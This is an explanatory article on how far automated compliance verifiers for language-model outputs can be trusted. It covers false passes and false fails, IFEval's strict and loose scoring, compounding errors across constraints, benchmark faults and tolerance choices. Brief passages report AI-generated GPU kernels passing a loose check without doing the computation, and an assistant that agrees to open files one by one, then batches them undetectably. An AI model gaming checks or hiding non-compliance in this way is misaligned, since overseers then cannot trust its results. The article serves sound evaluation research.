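# Strict and lenient verifiers: how far automated compliance checks can be trusted

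## What a compliance check is and the two ways it can be wrong

A compliance check tests whether a language model's response meets a requirement and returns pass or fail. The requirement is called a *constraint*, such as "at most 200 words", a fixed output format, or a clause of a safety policy. The program or model that does the checking is a *verifier*. Developers and researchers run verifiers over hundreds or thousands of responses and publish the share that passes, which most readers take to be the share that complies. The two figures can differ because verifiers make mistakes. A verifier may pass a response that breaks the constraint, which is a *false pass*, or fail a response that meets it, which is a *false fail*. Loosening a check tends to remove false fails but add false passes, so the strictness of the check affects the published figure even when the model stays the same.

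### Rules, tests and judges

The simplest verifiers match strings and count things. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely copied benchmark of 541 prompts. It uses 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences or a ban on commas, and leaves out requests like "write with a funny tone" because the standard is unclear. Edge cases remain, such as an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has arguably complied, but the bold type adds asterisks to the raw text, so a plain string comparison fails it.

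The usual verifier for program code runs tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, accepts a model's code change only if every test attached to the problem passes afterwards. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, with at least six experienced engineers on each. In 35.5% of them, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the problem description did not specify. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a correct solution that names the function differently crashes the tests on loading. The tests never ran on that solution, so the result is strictly *no verdict*, but the benchmark counts it as a fail.

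OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently, so the percentages do not apply to the full set of 500. The audit found material flaws of some kind in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. Even if all the other problems are sound, that is about a sixth of the full set.

Executed tests also pass wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, cites an automated attack that found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled. Because the attack searched specifically for such patches, ordinary wrong patches may pass far less often.

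Some constraints are too hard for a short program to check, so evaluators use a *judge*, a language model that works from a rubric or a policy. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI measures adherence to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The evaluation has 596 prompts, each with a short rubric. In one prompt, the developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. Any response other than one haiku breaks the constraint. A short program could count the lines, but it would have trouble telling a haiku from three short lines of apology. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. If OpenAI had set the threshold at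 5, every model's compliance rate would have been the same or higher.

### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty decades before language models. They use the term *test oracle* for whatever decides whether a program's output on a test is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978. A verifier is a test oracle for a language model's output.

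The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and it can be harder than producing the behaviour. Barr and colleagues recall the "non-testable programs" that Davis and Weyuker described, which people write to find an answer they don't already have, so they have nothing to compare the output with. Baral and Offutt give a simpler example in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, a function that takes a collection of strings and returns one at random. The function is easy to write, but testing it requires calling it many times and checking statistically whether the returned strings are random. Testers who check only that the output belongs to the collection will pass a function that always returns the same string from it.

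Constraints on language models vary widely in how hard they are to check. Counting 200 words is no harder than writing them, but deciding whether an agent followed an honesty clause throughout a long task may take more skill and time than the task itself. Using a language model as the judge does not remove this difficulty. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, Mughal and Bilal (2026) point out that the label "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is produced but gives no reason to trust it. They ask what could be cited to defend a challenged verdict, and in just over half the work they reviewed there was no specification to cite. Compliance checking has the advantage of a written constraint, although people can still disagree about what it means. Testers also have partial methods for cases where the right answer is unknown, such as metamorphic relations, which compare the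 results for two related inputs.

### Soundness and completeness

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, borrowed two terms from software verification for the ways in which an oracle can be reliable. Carried over to compliance, they read:

- A check is *sound* if every response that it passes complies, so there are no false passes.
- A check is *complete* if it passes every response that complies, so there are no false fails.

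Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness in the same way, against a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, though they concede that nobody can know this oracle except in the most trivial cases. Neither property is worth much alone, because a check can be complete by passing everything or sound by failing everything. Barr and colleagues say that oracles cannot in general be both, so the evaluator has to decide how much of each error to accept.

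Staats and colleagues illustrate both failures. An oracle with an expected value of 1⅓ will reject an output of 1.3334, even though the application may need no more accuracy than that. Such an oracle is incomplete because it is too precise. When an oracle is unsound, it is usually because it checks too little. An oracle that checks only some of a program's outputs misses every fault in the rest. Similarly, a format check that only confirms a response is valid JSON will pass an empty object.

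They add that most oracles in testing are complete by design and that few are sound. This generalisation does not hold for language-model verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers have a precision of at least 0.99, so hardly any of their passes are wrong, but an average recall of only 0.86 to 0.93, so they fail between 7% and 14% of correct answers. Judges usually make the opposite error and pass wrong answers. The survey concludes that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it, so a builder cannot infer it from the type of verifier.

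A builder also can't count on finding a check's errors by inspection. In *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019) asked 39 participants whether individual assertions (conditions that a program's state must satisfy at a certain point) could raise a false alarm, miss a fault, or do neither. The answers were right 29% of the time. In a preliminary study by Baral and Offutt, 28 of 93 tests that triggered a failure in the program did not report it. Tests written by full-time software testers did worst, missing 9 of 17 failures. The samples are small, but both results are reasons to measure a check's errors.

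Papers on those errors use "false positive" in opposite senses. In software testing, Jahangirova and colleagues use it for a false alarm, where the oracle rejects a correct state, while Baral and Offutt use it for incorrect behaviour that a test marks as correct. In Baral and Offutt's example, a program holds the surname "Borgg", a misspelling of "Borg", but the test passes because its assertion compares only the first name. They call this a false positive; by the definitions of Jahangirova and colleagues it is a false negative. The difference is whether "positive" means that the oracle found a fault or that the output passed. Work on reinforcement learning, in which a verifier's verdict serves as the reward that trains the model, follows Baral and Offutt's usage. Gupta and Joshi, for example, define a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. Zhou and colleagues also use the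 term in Baral and Offutt's sense in IFEval. A "5% false-positive rate" in one of these papers may therefore describe the opposite error from the same phrase in another. The terms "false pass" and "false fail" avoid this confusion because they state the verdict.

### When one check is stricter than another

A check's strictness is better defined by what it passes than by its wording or reputation. Check A is *stricter* than check B, and B *more lenient* than A, if B passes everything that A passes and something more. Staats and colleagues order oracles in the same way by "power": oracle A is at least as powerful as oracle B on a set of tests if B passes every test that A passes. Adding assertions to an oracle can make it more powerful but never less, and adding conditions to a compliance check can make it stricter but never more lenient.

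Nesting alone guarantees that moving from A to B never lowers the pass rate, creates a false fail or removes a false pass.

IFEval's strict metric checks only the original response. The loose metric checks eight versions: the original and those produced by stripping asterisks, deleting the first line, deleting the last line, or any combination of these edits. A response passes if any version does, so every response that passes the strict metric also passes the loose one. The edits let the bold sentence about the cake pass, as well as responses that open with "Sure, here it is:". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a line can also bring an overlong response under its word limit, so that it passes when it should fail. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, and *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, still use both a strict and a loose setting.

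Many pairs of checks are not nested, meaning that each passes some responses that the other fails. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had 10.4% false fails and no false passes, while a language-model verifier had 16.2% false fails and 33.6% false passes. The model passed a third of the wrong answers, all of which the rule failed, but it also failed more of the correct answers than the rule did, so neither is simply stricter. Error rates can rule out nesting but cannot establish it, because two checks whose rates are consistent with nesting may still disagree in both directions on individual responses. A string match and a language-model judge will seldom be nested, so replacing one with the other changes what the evaluation measures as well as how strict it is.

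### From error rates to the reported pass rate

An evaluation reports the *observed pass rate* q, the share of responses that the check passes. This rate depends on the *true compliance rate* π, which is the share of responses that comply, and on the check's two error rates. The *false-pass rate* α is the share of non-compliant responses that the check passes, and the *false-fail rate* β is the share of compliant responses that it fails.

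A response can pass in two ways. Either it complies and the check rightly passes it, which happens with probability π(1 − β), or it breaks the constraint and the check wrongly passes it, with probability (1 − π)α. No response can do both, so the probabilities add:

q = π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives

q = α + (1 − α − β)π

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation in both forms and solves it for π. This step requires estimates of α and β and adds its own uncertainty.

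The second form is a straight line from α, the score of a model that never complies, to 1 − β, the score of a model that always complies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that has α = 30% and β = 10%, so a model that never complies scores 30% and one that always complies scores 90%. If α and β add up to 100%, the line is flat and the pass rate carries no information about compliance.

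Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, 800 of which comply, and two checks score them. The strict check has β = 10% and α = 1%, and the lenient check has β = 1% and α = 20%.

| | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant responses that pass | 720 | 792 |
| Compliant responses that fail (false fails) | 80 | 8 |
| Non-compliant responses that pass (false passes) | 2 | 40 |
| Non-compliant responses that fail | 198 | 160 |
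| Observed pass rate | 72.2% | 83.2% |

The two reported pass rates differ by 11 points over the same 1,000 responses, and neither matches the true compliance rate of 80%. If every response that passes the strict check also passes the lenient one, the gap consists of 110 responses that only the lenient check passes. Of these, 72 comply and 38 do not, but an evaluator could not work out that split from the gap alone. On IFEval's prompt-level measure, which counts a prompt as passed only when the response follows every instruction in it, GPT-4 scored 76.89% strict and 79.30% loose. The difference is 13 of 541 prompts, and an evaluator cannot tell from the two scores how many of those 13 responses complied.

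The strict and lenient figures bracket the true compliance rate in the table, but they won't for every model. At a true rate of 5%, the same strict check reports about 5.5% and the lenient one 24%, both too high. A check's errors cancel only when the true rate π equals α/(α + β), which is about 9% for the strict check and 95% for the lenient one. The check overstates compliance below that rate and understates it above. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats the raw pass rate as unbiased only when the judge is perfect, which is the safer working rule because nobody knows π beforehand.

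The error rates α and β are also easy to confuse with other percentages. The strict check fails 278 responses, and 80 of these comply, so 29% of its fails are wrong although β is only 10%. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% proved correct. Like the 29%, that figure is a share of rejections, so using it as β in the formula would be a mistake.

Comparisons between models based on these numbers are less reliable than the formula suggests, because α and β can differ from one model to the next. If a model complies 80% of the time but often uses bold type that causes 10% false fails, it scores 72.2% with α at 1%. A plainer model that complies 75% of the time, with both error rates at 1%, scores 74.5% and ranks higher despite complying less often. Guo and Wolfe report 89% compliance for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A difference of little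 more than two percentage points in the judge's false-fail rate between the two models could produce that gap by itself.

Release decisions draw on safety evaluations too. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. If a developer set its bar at 75% compliance, it would withhold the model under the strict check in the table and release it under the lenient one. Developers also pledge that their models will follow published guidelines, and Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, built an automated audit because it was unclear whether the models do. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* lists evaluation results as evidence that outsiders can use to judge such a pledge. To interpret a compliance rate, outsiders also need the check's two error rates.

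## Deciding what counts as compliance and writing the text check

Whether a response complies often depends on how it will be used. Suppose a prompt asks for output in JSON, a format for structured data, and the model opens with "Here is the data you asked for:". A program that parses the whole response will stop with an error at that line, while a person will skip it and read on. Similarly, bold type around a required phrase affects a script that searches the raw text but not a human reader.

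The builder of a check should first decide whether a program or a person will use the response, because the code will apply a standard even if the builder hasn't chosen one. Passing the whole response to a standard JSON parser applies the program's standard. Parsing only the text between curly brackets applies the human reader's standard, so the check will pass responses that crash the program.

### What to write down for each constraint

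Once the use is clear, the builder can write a short entry for each constraint that states what must hold, what may vary and what evidence the check will receive. For "at most 200 words" in an email to a customer, the entry might read:

- *Must hold:* the body of the email has no more than 200 words.
- *May vary:* bold type, line breaks and the wording of the subject line, which does not count towards the total.
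- *Evidence:* the final response, without any reasoning that the model wrote first. If the model reached its output limit before finishing, the result is no verdict.

Stating the permitted variation in the prompt also helps. One IFEval prompt asks for the entire output in JSON and adds that the model can use "markdown ticks", the marks that fence off a block of code. A check that rejects a fenced response is therefore wrong. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this kind of agreement between prompt and check a condition of a sound test item. The prompt must be clear, the checking code must be able to verify what the prompt asks for, the code's settings must match the prompt, and a capable model must be able to satisfy all the instructions at once.

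*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls it an "instruction–verifier mismatch" when a verifier checks behaviour the instruction does not specify or rejects solutions the instruction permits. Both are false fails, so a builder should add the reverse case, in which a verifier accepts what the instruction forbids. To prevent mismatches, each instruction in the benchmark states which interface the verifier will use and which outputs must match the reference. On many steps, the agent can also run public checks to confirm its reading of the instruction, while the graded cases stay hidden.

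Choosing which text to check needs as much care as choosing the rule. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a default IFEval setup that checks the reasoning as well as the answer. Under that setup, a comma in the reasoning breaks a ban on commas even though the user never reads it. A response can also pass wrongly if a required keyword appears only in the reasoning. The paper rescored two models on their final answers alone, at 77.6% and 78.2%, and warns that these scores are not comparable with the one previously published for one of them. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and removes the reasoning before scoring. Otherwise, the check would have examined extra text only when reasoning was on.

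Output limits can also affect compliance results. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) ran IFEval with a limit of 1,280 tokens (word fragments), while *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) allowed about 16,000, with reasoning switched on. A response cut off at the limit cannot end with a required phrase or close its JSON brackets, and a check that receives only the text will record a broken constraint.

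Some constraints govern how a model works, and whether it followed them may not show in its final text. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each file individually with a particular tool. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty files in one batched call. Under default conditions, the six models that Shin tested followed such instructions in none of 60 sessions. Nine people who judged sessions from the text alone correctly identified none of the 15 that complied. Shin's information-theoretic argument that no observer could detect the difference in the text may go too far, since language-model auditors recovered 40% in Shin's tests and the best of them 60%, but neither figure would support a reliable check. A verifier for this kind of constraint needs the log of tool calls and should return no verdict without it.

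### The structure of IFEval

IFEval is a good example because its rules are short and public, and many later benchmarks copy them. Its 25 instruction types fall into nine groups, which cover keywords, language, length, content, format, letter case, punctuation, the start or end of the response, and combinations such as giving two separate answers. Zhou and colleagues began with base prompts with one to three randomly chosen instructions. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the remaining prompts, then checked and edited each one by hand. The resulting 541 prompts contain 834 instructions, according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026).

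The benchmark checks these instructions but not the rest of the request, so a one-letter response can pass even when the prompt asks for a story, as *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

IFEval reports its strict and loose scores both by prompt and by instruction, which makes four scores in all. The instruction level gives the share of the 834 instructions that pass, whatever happens to the others in the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested two models in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the small version of Google's PaLM 2:

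| | Prompt level, strict | Prompt level, loose | Instruction level, strict | Instruction level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

These figures are old, but they show how much the choice of score can matter. The same GPT-4 responses could be reported as anything from 77% to 85%. The loose rule added 13 passing prompts for GPT-4 and 21 for PaLM 2 S, but the gap between the models was far too large for this to change their order. Scores are closer together now. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9%, which leaves about 22 failed prompts. If a dozen verdicts depended on asterisks or an opening line, that would be more than half the number of failures.

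### What the loose rule gets wrong

Zhou and colleagues offered the loose score as a complement to the strict one because deleting a line can make a response that is over its word limit pass. The deletions can remove whole paragraphs, since the code that Google Research (2024) released counts everything up to a line break as one line, and models usually write a paragraph without a break. If the limit is 100 words and a response has three paragraphs of 100 words each, deleting the first and last lines leaves only the middle paragraph, so the loose rule passes a response three times as long as the prompt allows. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on the next generation of Jais models, describes the loose rule as removing asterisks or "extraneous text" from the first or final line, but the code doesn't check whether the text is extraneous.

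The order of the loops causes a less obvious fault. For each instruction in a prompt, the code tries the eight versions of the response until one passes. The prompt passes if every instruction has passed on some version, even if the versions differ. Suppose a prompt asks for at least 50 words and no commas. The model writes "Sure, here it is:" on the first line, followed by a 48-word answer without commas. The full response meets the minimum with 52 words but contains a comma. Deleting the first line removes the comma but leaves only 48 words. The response passes the loose check even though none of the eight versions meets both instructions.

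This can happen on real IFEval items. One prompt tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering and to avoid commas, but the request itself contains a comma, so no response can do both. If the model repeats the request on one line and then answers without commas, the full response satisfies the instruction to repeat, and the version without its first line satisfies the comma ban. The loose rule therefore passes a response to a task that Dong and colleagues classify as impossible.

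Reversing the loops fixes this fault. The check should test all the instructions on each version and pass the prompt only if at least one version meets them all. This rule is stricter than the released loose score but more lenient than the strict score, because the original response is still among the versions. A deletion can still make the 300-word response pass.

A comment in the released code calls the loose test an "upper bound" for following instructions. The loose score is never below the strict one, but it can fall below the true compliance rate because IFEval's three edits do not cover every harmless variation. In an example from *CAPITU*, a response had to start with the word "Observando" and failed the check because its first token was "#", the mark for a heading. None of the three edits would remove that mark and keep the word.

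The strict score is not guaranteed to be a lower bound either. *CAPITU* treats its scores as lower bounds because of a hand audit of 100 automatic verdicts, in which an annotator agreed with all 53 passes and overturned 8 of the 47 fails. The result for passes is encouraging, but a sample of 53 could still contain no errors if 5% of all passes were wrong. *CAPITU* also reports a false-fail rate of 8%, but this is a share of all 100 verdicts. The check failed 8 of the 61 responses the annotator judged compliant, so the rate β is about 13%.

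### Which edits suit which constraints

IFEval applies the same three edits (removing asterisks, the first line, or the last line) to every instruction type, but an edit that is harmless for one type can remove a violation of another. An edit is safe for a constraint if it never lets a response that breaks the constraint pass. By that test, the three edits divide as follows.

| Constraint | Removing asterisks | Deleting the first or last line |
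|---|---|---|
| At least N words, sentences or uses of a keyword | Safe, and useful when bold type splits a phrase | Safe but useless, since it can only lower the count |
| At most N, or exactly N | Safe unless the asterisks are part of what the check counts | Unsafe, because it can remove the excess |
| No commas, or no forbidden words | Little use | Unsafe, because it can remove the violation |
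| A set phrase at the end, with nothing after it | Safe for a human reader | Unsafe, because it can remove the text that the constraint forbids |
| The request repeated first, with nothing before it | Safe for a human reader | Unsafe, for the same reason |
| The entire response in lowercase or in one language | Safe | Unsafe, because the constraint covers every line |
| Markdown bullets, highlights or asterisk separators | Unsuitable, because the asterisks are the evidence | Unsafe for exact counts: a fifth bullet on the last line disappears |
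| The entire output in JSON, for a program | Unsafe, because the program receives the asterisks | Unsafe, because the program receives the line |

In every row, deleting a line is either useless or unsafe. It makes sense only when the constraint applies to part of the response, such as the email and not the chat around it. The entry for the constraint should then specify that part, and the check should extract it. The simplest way is to ask the model to put the email between two markers, so that the check can count only the words between them. Responses without the markers then need a separate rule. Another way is to keep a list of common opening and closing phrases and delete a line only if it matches one. This will miss some phrases, but it will not delete a paragraph of the answer.

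Bans need the opposite logic from requirements. When a phrase must appear, a check can accept the response if any version passes, since a reader who sees the phrase in bold has still seen it. But suppose the prompt forbids the phrase "artificial intelligence" and the model writes it with only the first word in bold. A plain search of the raw text misses the phrase because asterisks split it, so the strict check wrongly passes the response. The loose check passes it too, because it accepts the original version. For a ban, the check should require every version to pass, or remove the formatting first and test only the result.

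These rules decide which kinds of deviation to accept. How far over a numerical limit a response may go is a separate choice.

### How current reports use the scores

Recent reports differ in which IFEval scores they give. *Jais 3* and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* give all four, while *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* and *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* give strict scores at both the prompt and instruction levels. Evaluation software differs too. EvalScope offers the four scores separately, while the headline figure in Inspect Evals' *IFEval* is their average. For GPT-4 in 2023, that average would be 81.3%. It doesn't estimate any single compliance rate, because it combines prompt-level and instruction-level scores under both strict and lenient standards.

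The gap between strict and loose scores can be as large as the effects researchers want to measure. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* compares ways of training a model to predict several tokens at once, and its proposed method beats a standard baseline by 2.22 points, or 12 prompts, on the strict prompt-level score. GPT-4's strict and loose scores differ by 13 prompts. Because the paper scores every method by the same rule, the comparison is fair unless the training methods also change how often the model uses bold type or opening lines. Reporting both scores would help readers see whether the methods do this.

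Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench as a successor to IFEval because they found that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types. IFBench's 300 prompts combine 58 new types of instruction with real user requests, and people checked that each pair made sense. Ai2's documentation for the code, which has the same title as the paper, lists Claude 4 Sonnet at 91.3% on IFEval and 42.3% on IFBench.

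Two IFBench scores labelled "accuracy" may come from different checks. Pyatkin and colleagues compute both strict and loose accuracy, but Ai2, the research institute that publishes the benchmark, says the paper generally reports the prompt-level loose score. Liquid AI's *IFBench* also reports that score, averaged over five attempts at each prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports the prompt-level strict score instead.

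The loose convention is also harder to defend on IFBench than on IFEval, because many of the new constraints concern exact counts, ratios and copying. One requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. A response with five statements and two questions misses that ratio, but if its last line is a single statement, deleting that line leaves four statements and two questions, which meets it. Liquid AI justifies the loose mode as a way to keep a "harmless wrapper" from failing a correct answer, but the line deleted here is part of the answer.

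An odd score can be a sign of a problem with the evidence or the check. In Ai2's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 65.4% on IFEval, while Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, scores 86.3%. On the harder IFBench, Gemini leads Qwen by 52.3% to 35.0%. The documentation has no explanation for this. Gemini could have a real weakness, but trailing by 21 points on only the easier test is a reason to read the failed responses before concluding that it does.

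"Loose" can also mean that the requirement is relaxed while the text stays the same. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, has a language model judge each constraint by several points of evidence, each marked as main or secondary. Its strict mode requires every point, and its loose mode requires only the main ones. A strict–loose gap on *SciIF* therefore measures something quite different from one on IFEval. A report that gives a loose score should state the rule behind it.

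### Several constraints in one prompt

Prompt-level scoring multiplies the errors of the individual checks. Suppose a prompt has three constraints, and each check wrongly fails 5% of the responses that meet its constraint. If the errors are independent, a fully compliant response passes all three checks with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The other 14% fail. For k constraints, each with false-fail rate β, the false-fail rate of the whole prompt is

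1 − (1 − β)^k

The rate reaches 40% with ten constraints. IFScale, one of 36 benchmarks that Dong and colleagues survey, puts between 10 and 500 keyword instructions in a single task. With 500 instructions, a false-fail rate of 0.1% per instruction would fail 39% of perfect responses if the score required every instruction to pass. So when a curve shows models getting worse as constraints are added, part of the decline may come from errors in the check.

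The independence assumption can fail because real errors often share a cause. For example, an opening line with a comma and a capital letter can fail both a ban on commas and a lowercase rule. The joint rate for the three checks is 5% if their errors always coincide and 15% if they never do. The average rate can also hide large differences between checks. *CAPITU*'s eight false fails all came from three of its checking functions, so prompts that use those functions will lose many more compliant responses than the rest. A builder should estimate β for each constraint type and then measure the joint rate on responses that meet every constraint.

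Joint scoring makes false passes less likely. A response that breaks one of the three constraints passes the prompt only if the check for that constraint is wrong and the other two are right. With false-pass and false-fail rates both at 5%, the probability is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 4.5%. For a response that breaks two constraints, it is about 0.2%. Joint scoring is therefore stricter than the individual checks, and a tolerance that seems generous for one constraint may be too tight for a prompt with several. To keep the joint false-fail rate at 5% with three constraints, each check's false-fail rate can be only about 1.7%.

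The instruction-level score avoids this compounding because each verdict counts once. But it also gives credit for partial compliance, which may be useless to the user. A program that needs valid JSON and a particular field cannot use a response with only one of them. The choice of scoring level, like the choice of tolerance, should depend on how the output will be used.

### Faulty checks and faulty tasks

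Some failures that look like errors in the check are flaws in the task, because the prompt contradicts itself or no response could satisfy it. Making the check more lenient only hides these flaws. To find out which is at fault, the builder can show the prompt and the response to someone who has not seen the code or the verdict. The check needs repair if that person is confident that the response complies, and the task needs repair if they can't tell or can see that no response would comply.

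Dong and colleagues found both kinds of fault in IFEval, despite the manual review that every prompt had received. They list 49 revised prompts, or 9% of the benchmark:

| Fault | Prompts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for all capitals or all lowercase, but the check also requires English | 29 | Fails compliant responses in other languages |
| The prompt asks for two responses, but the check also requires them to differ | 4 | Fails a repeated answer that the prompt does not rule out |
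| The prompt asks for at least N sections, but the check requires exactly N | 1 | Fails compliant responses with more sections |
| The prompt allows only one language but requires words from another | 3 | No response can meet the prompt literally |
| The settings of the check contradict the prompt | 5 | Can reverse the verdict |
| A typing error in the prompt | 1 | Asks for six asterisks but shows seven |
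| Two instructions in the prompt conflict | 6 | No response can satisfy both |

The total of 49 overstates the effect on scores. The largest group matters only if a model answers an English prompt in another language, which should be rare. The five prompts with contradictory settings are more serious. In one, the instruction is to use the letter "o" at least six times, but the check requires fewer than six. A response to that prompt passes only if it breaks the instruction, so both error rates are 100%. If the other four are similar, a model that followed every IFEval instruction would fail these five prompts and the six with conflicting instructions, so its strict score could not exceed about 98%.

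Dong and colleagues also found a fault in the code. One prompt required the character "#" at least four times, but the function that counts characters accepted only the letters a to z. The prompt was valid, so they changed the function.

In most other cases they rewrote the prompt to match the check, by adding "in English" or replacing "at least 5 sections" with "exactly 5 sections". This makes the item consistent, but the benchmark's requirements then come from the old code. Changing the prompt also takes more work than changing the check, because every model has to answer again, while a new check can be run on stored responses. GPT-5's 95.9% comes from the repaired prompts and GPT-4's 76.89% from the originals, so the two models were not tested on quite the same prompts.

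Benchmarks for agents can go wrong in more places. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, sort faults by whether they lie in the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script or the computing environment. In one task, the instruction names one data file and the reference solution reads another. In another task, the instruction specifies SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, as the format for drugs, but the script looks for drug names. Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review. When a fault could be classified under either the instruction or the reference solution, Tu and colleagues chose the instruction, because task writers tend to leave their own assumptions unstated there.

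Language models can find many of these mismatches before anyone runs the benchmark. Tu and colleagues give a model each task's instruction, reference solution, script and environment and ask it to look for contradictions, at a cost of under $15 for 50 complex tasks. On tasks that experts had already reviewed, a combination of five models exactly matched 83.3% of the issues the experts had found. Dong and colleagues put the code of the checking functions into the model's prompt, so that it compares each test prompt with what the code does. Their checker caught 898 of 900 faults they had deliberately introduced, though accidental faults may be harder to spot.

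The last safeguard is to read the failures. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a verifier for coding agents, of which 24 caused false fails and 2 caused false passes. In all but one case, the research team first blamed the model. The team may have found more false fails partly because people are more likely to investigate a surprising fail than a pass.

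## Choosing a numerical tolerance

Many constraints contain a number, such as a word limit or the expected result of a calculation, and the check needs a rule for how close a response has to come. Most software tests use this one:

|x − y| ≤ a + r|y|

Here x is the value under test, y is the reference value, a is the *absolute tolerance* and r is the *relative tolerance*. The absolute part gives the same margin for every reference value, while the relative part grows with the reference. If a is zero and r is 0.0001, the margin is 1 around 10,000 but only 0.01 around 100, so the check accepts 10,001 and rejects 101, although both are off by one. Allowing a larger error for a larger value makes sense for a measured length but not for a count. One audit found that off-by-one answers were accepted from 10,000 upward.

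An absolute tolerance fails in the opposite way when values are small. KernelBench is a benchmark in which language models write GPU kernels, short programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. It compares each kernel's output with a reference and, for 16-bit numbers, sets both a and r to 0.01. In one problem every correct value is about 0.0000025, so an output of all zeros is well within the tolerance. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two generated kernels that passed this way without performing the computation.

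The effect of the relative tolerance, r, also depends on which value it multiplies. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the new kernel's output, not the reference. With r at 0.01 the difference is negligible. With r at 0.5 and the absolute tolerance, a, at zero, a positive answer could be twice the reference and still pass, instead of one and a half times, and with r at 1 no overestimate would fail.

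For a limit such as "at most 200 words", the margin applies on one side only, and the limit takes the place of y. A relative tolerance of 2% then allows 4 extra words on a limit of 200, 40 on a limit of 2,000 and none on a limit of 20. The builder should choose between a and r based on the error they expect. If a counter wrongly includes the subject line, it adds a few words whatever the length of the email, so the tolerance should be absolute. A relative tolerance is better for a counter that splits hyphenated words, because that error grows with the length of the text.

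Software testers call a comparison that allows a tolerance an *oracle approximation*. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of deep-learning libraries in which up to 25% of assertions used one. Developers usually pick the tolerance by intuition, and it tends to widen over time. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. In one library, a test had both a and r set to 0.5 while a fault was corrupting the outputs. The developers tightened the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01 when they fixed the fault. Developers have more reason to loosen a test than to tighten it, because a false fail interrupts their work and they usually don't notice a false pass.

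### Fitting the tail of correct runs

One way to replace intuition is to measure how much correct results vary. Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021), in *FLEX*, built a tool that does this for machine-learning tests that sometimes fail on unchanged code because the algorithm uses random numbers. FLEX works in four steps:

1. Run the test 100 times and record the value that it compares with its bound.
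2. Pick a threshold T and keep only the values above it, which form the tail of the distribution.
3. Fit a curve to the amounts by which those values exceed T. If the fit is poor or the tail is too heavy, run the test more times, up to about 3,000.
4. Set the new bound at a high percentile of the fitted curve, such as the 99.9th.

The curve in the third step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record. For a wide class of continuous distributions, the excess over a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

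P(X − T ≤ z | X > T) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

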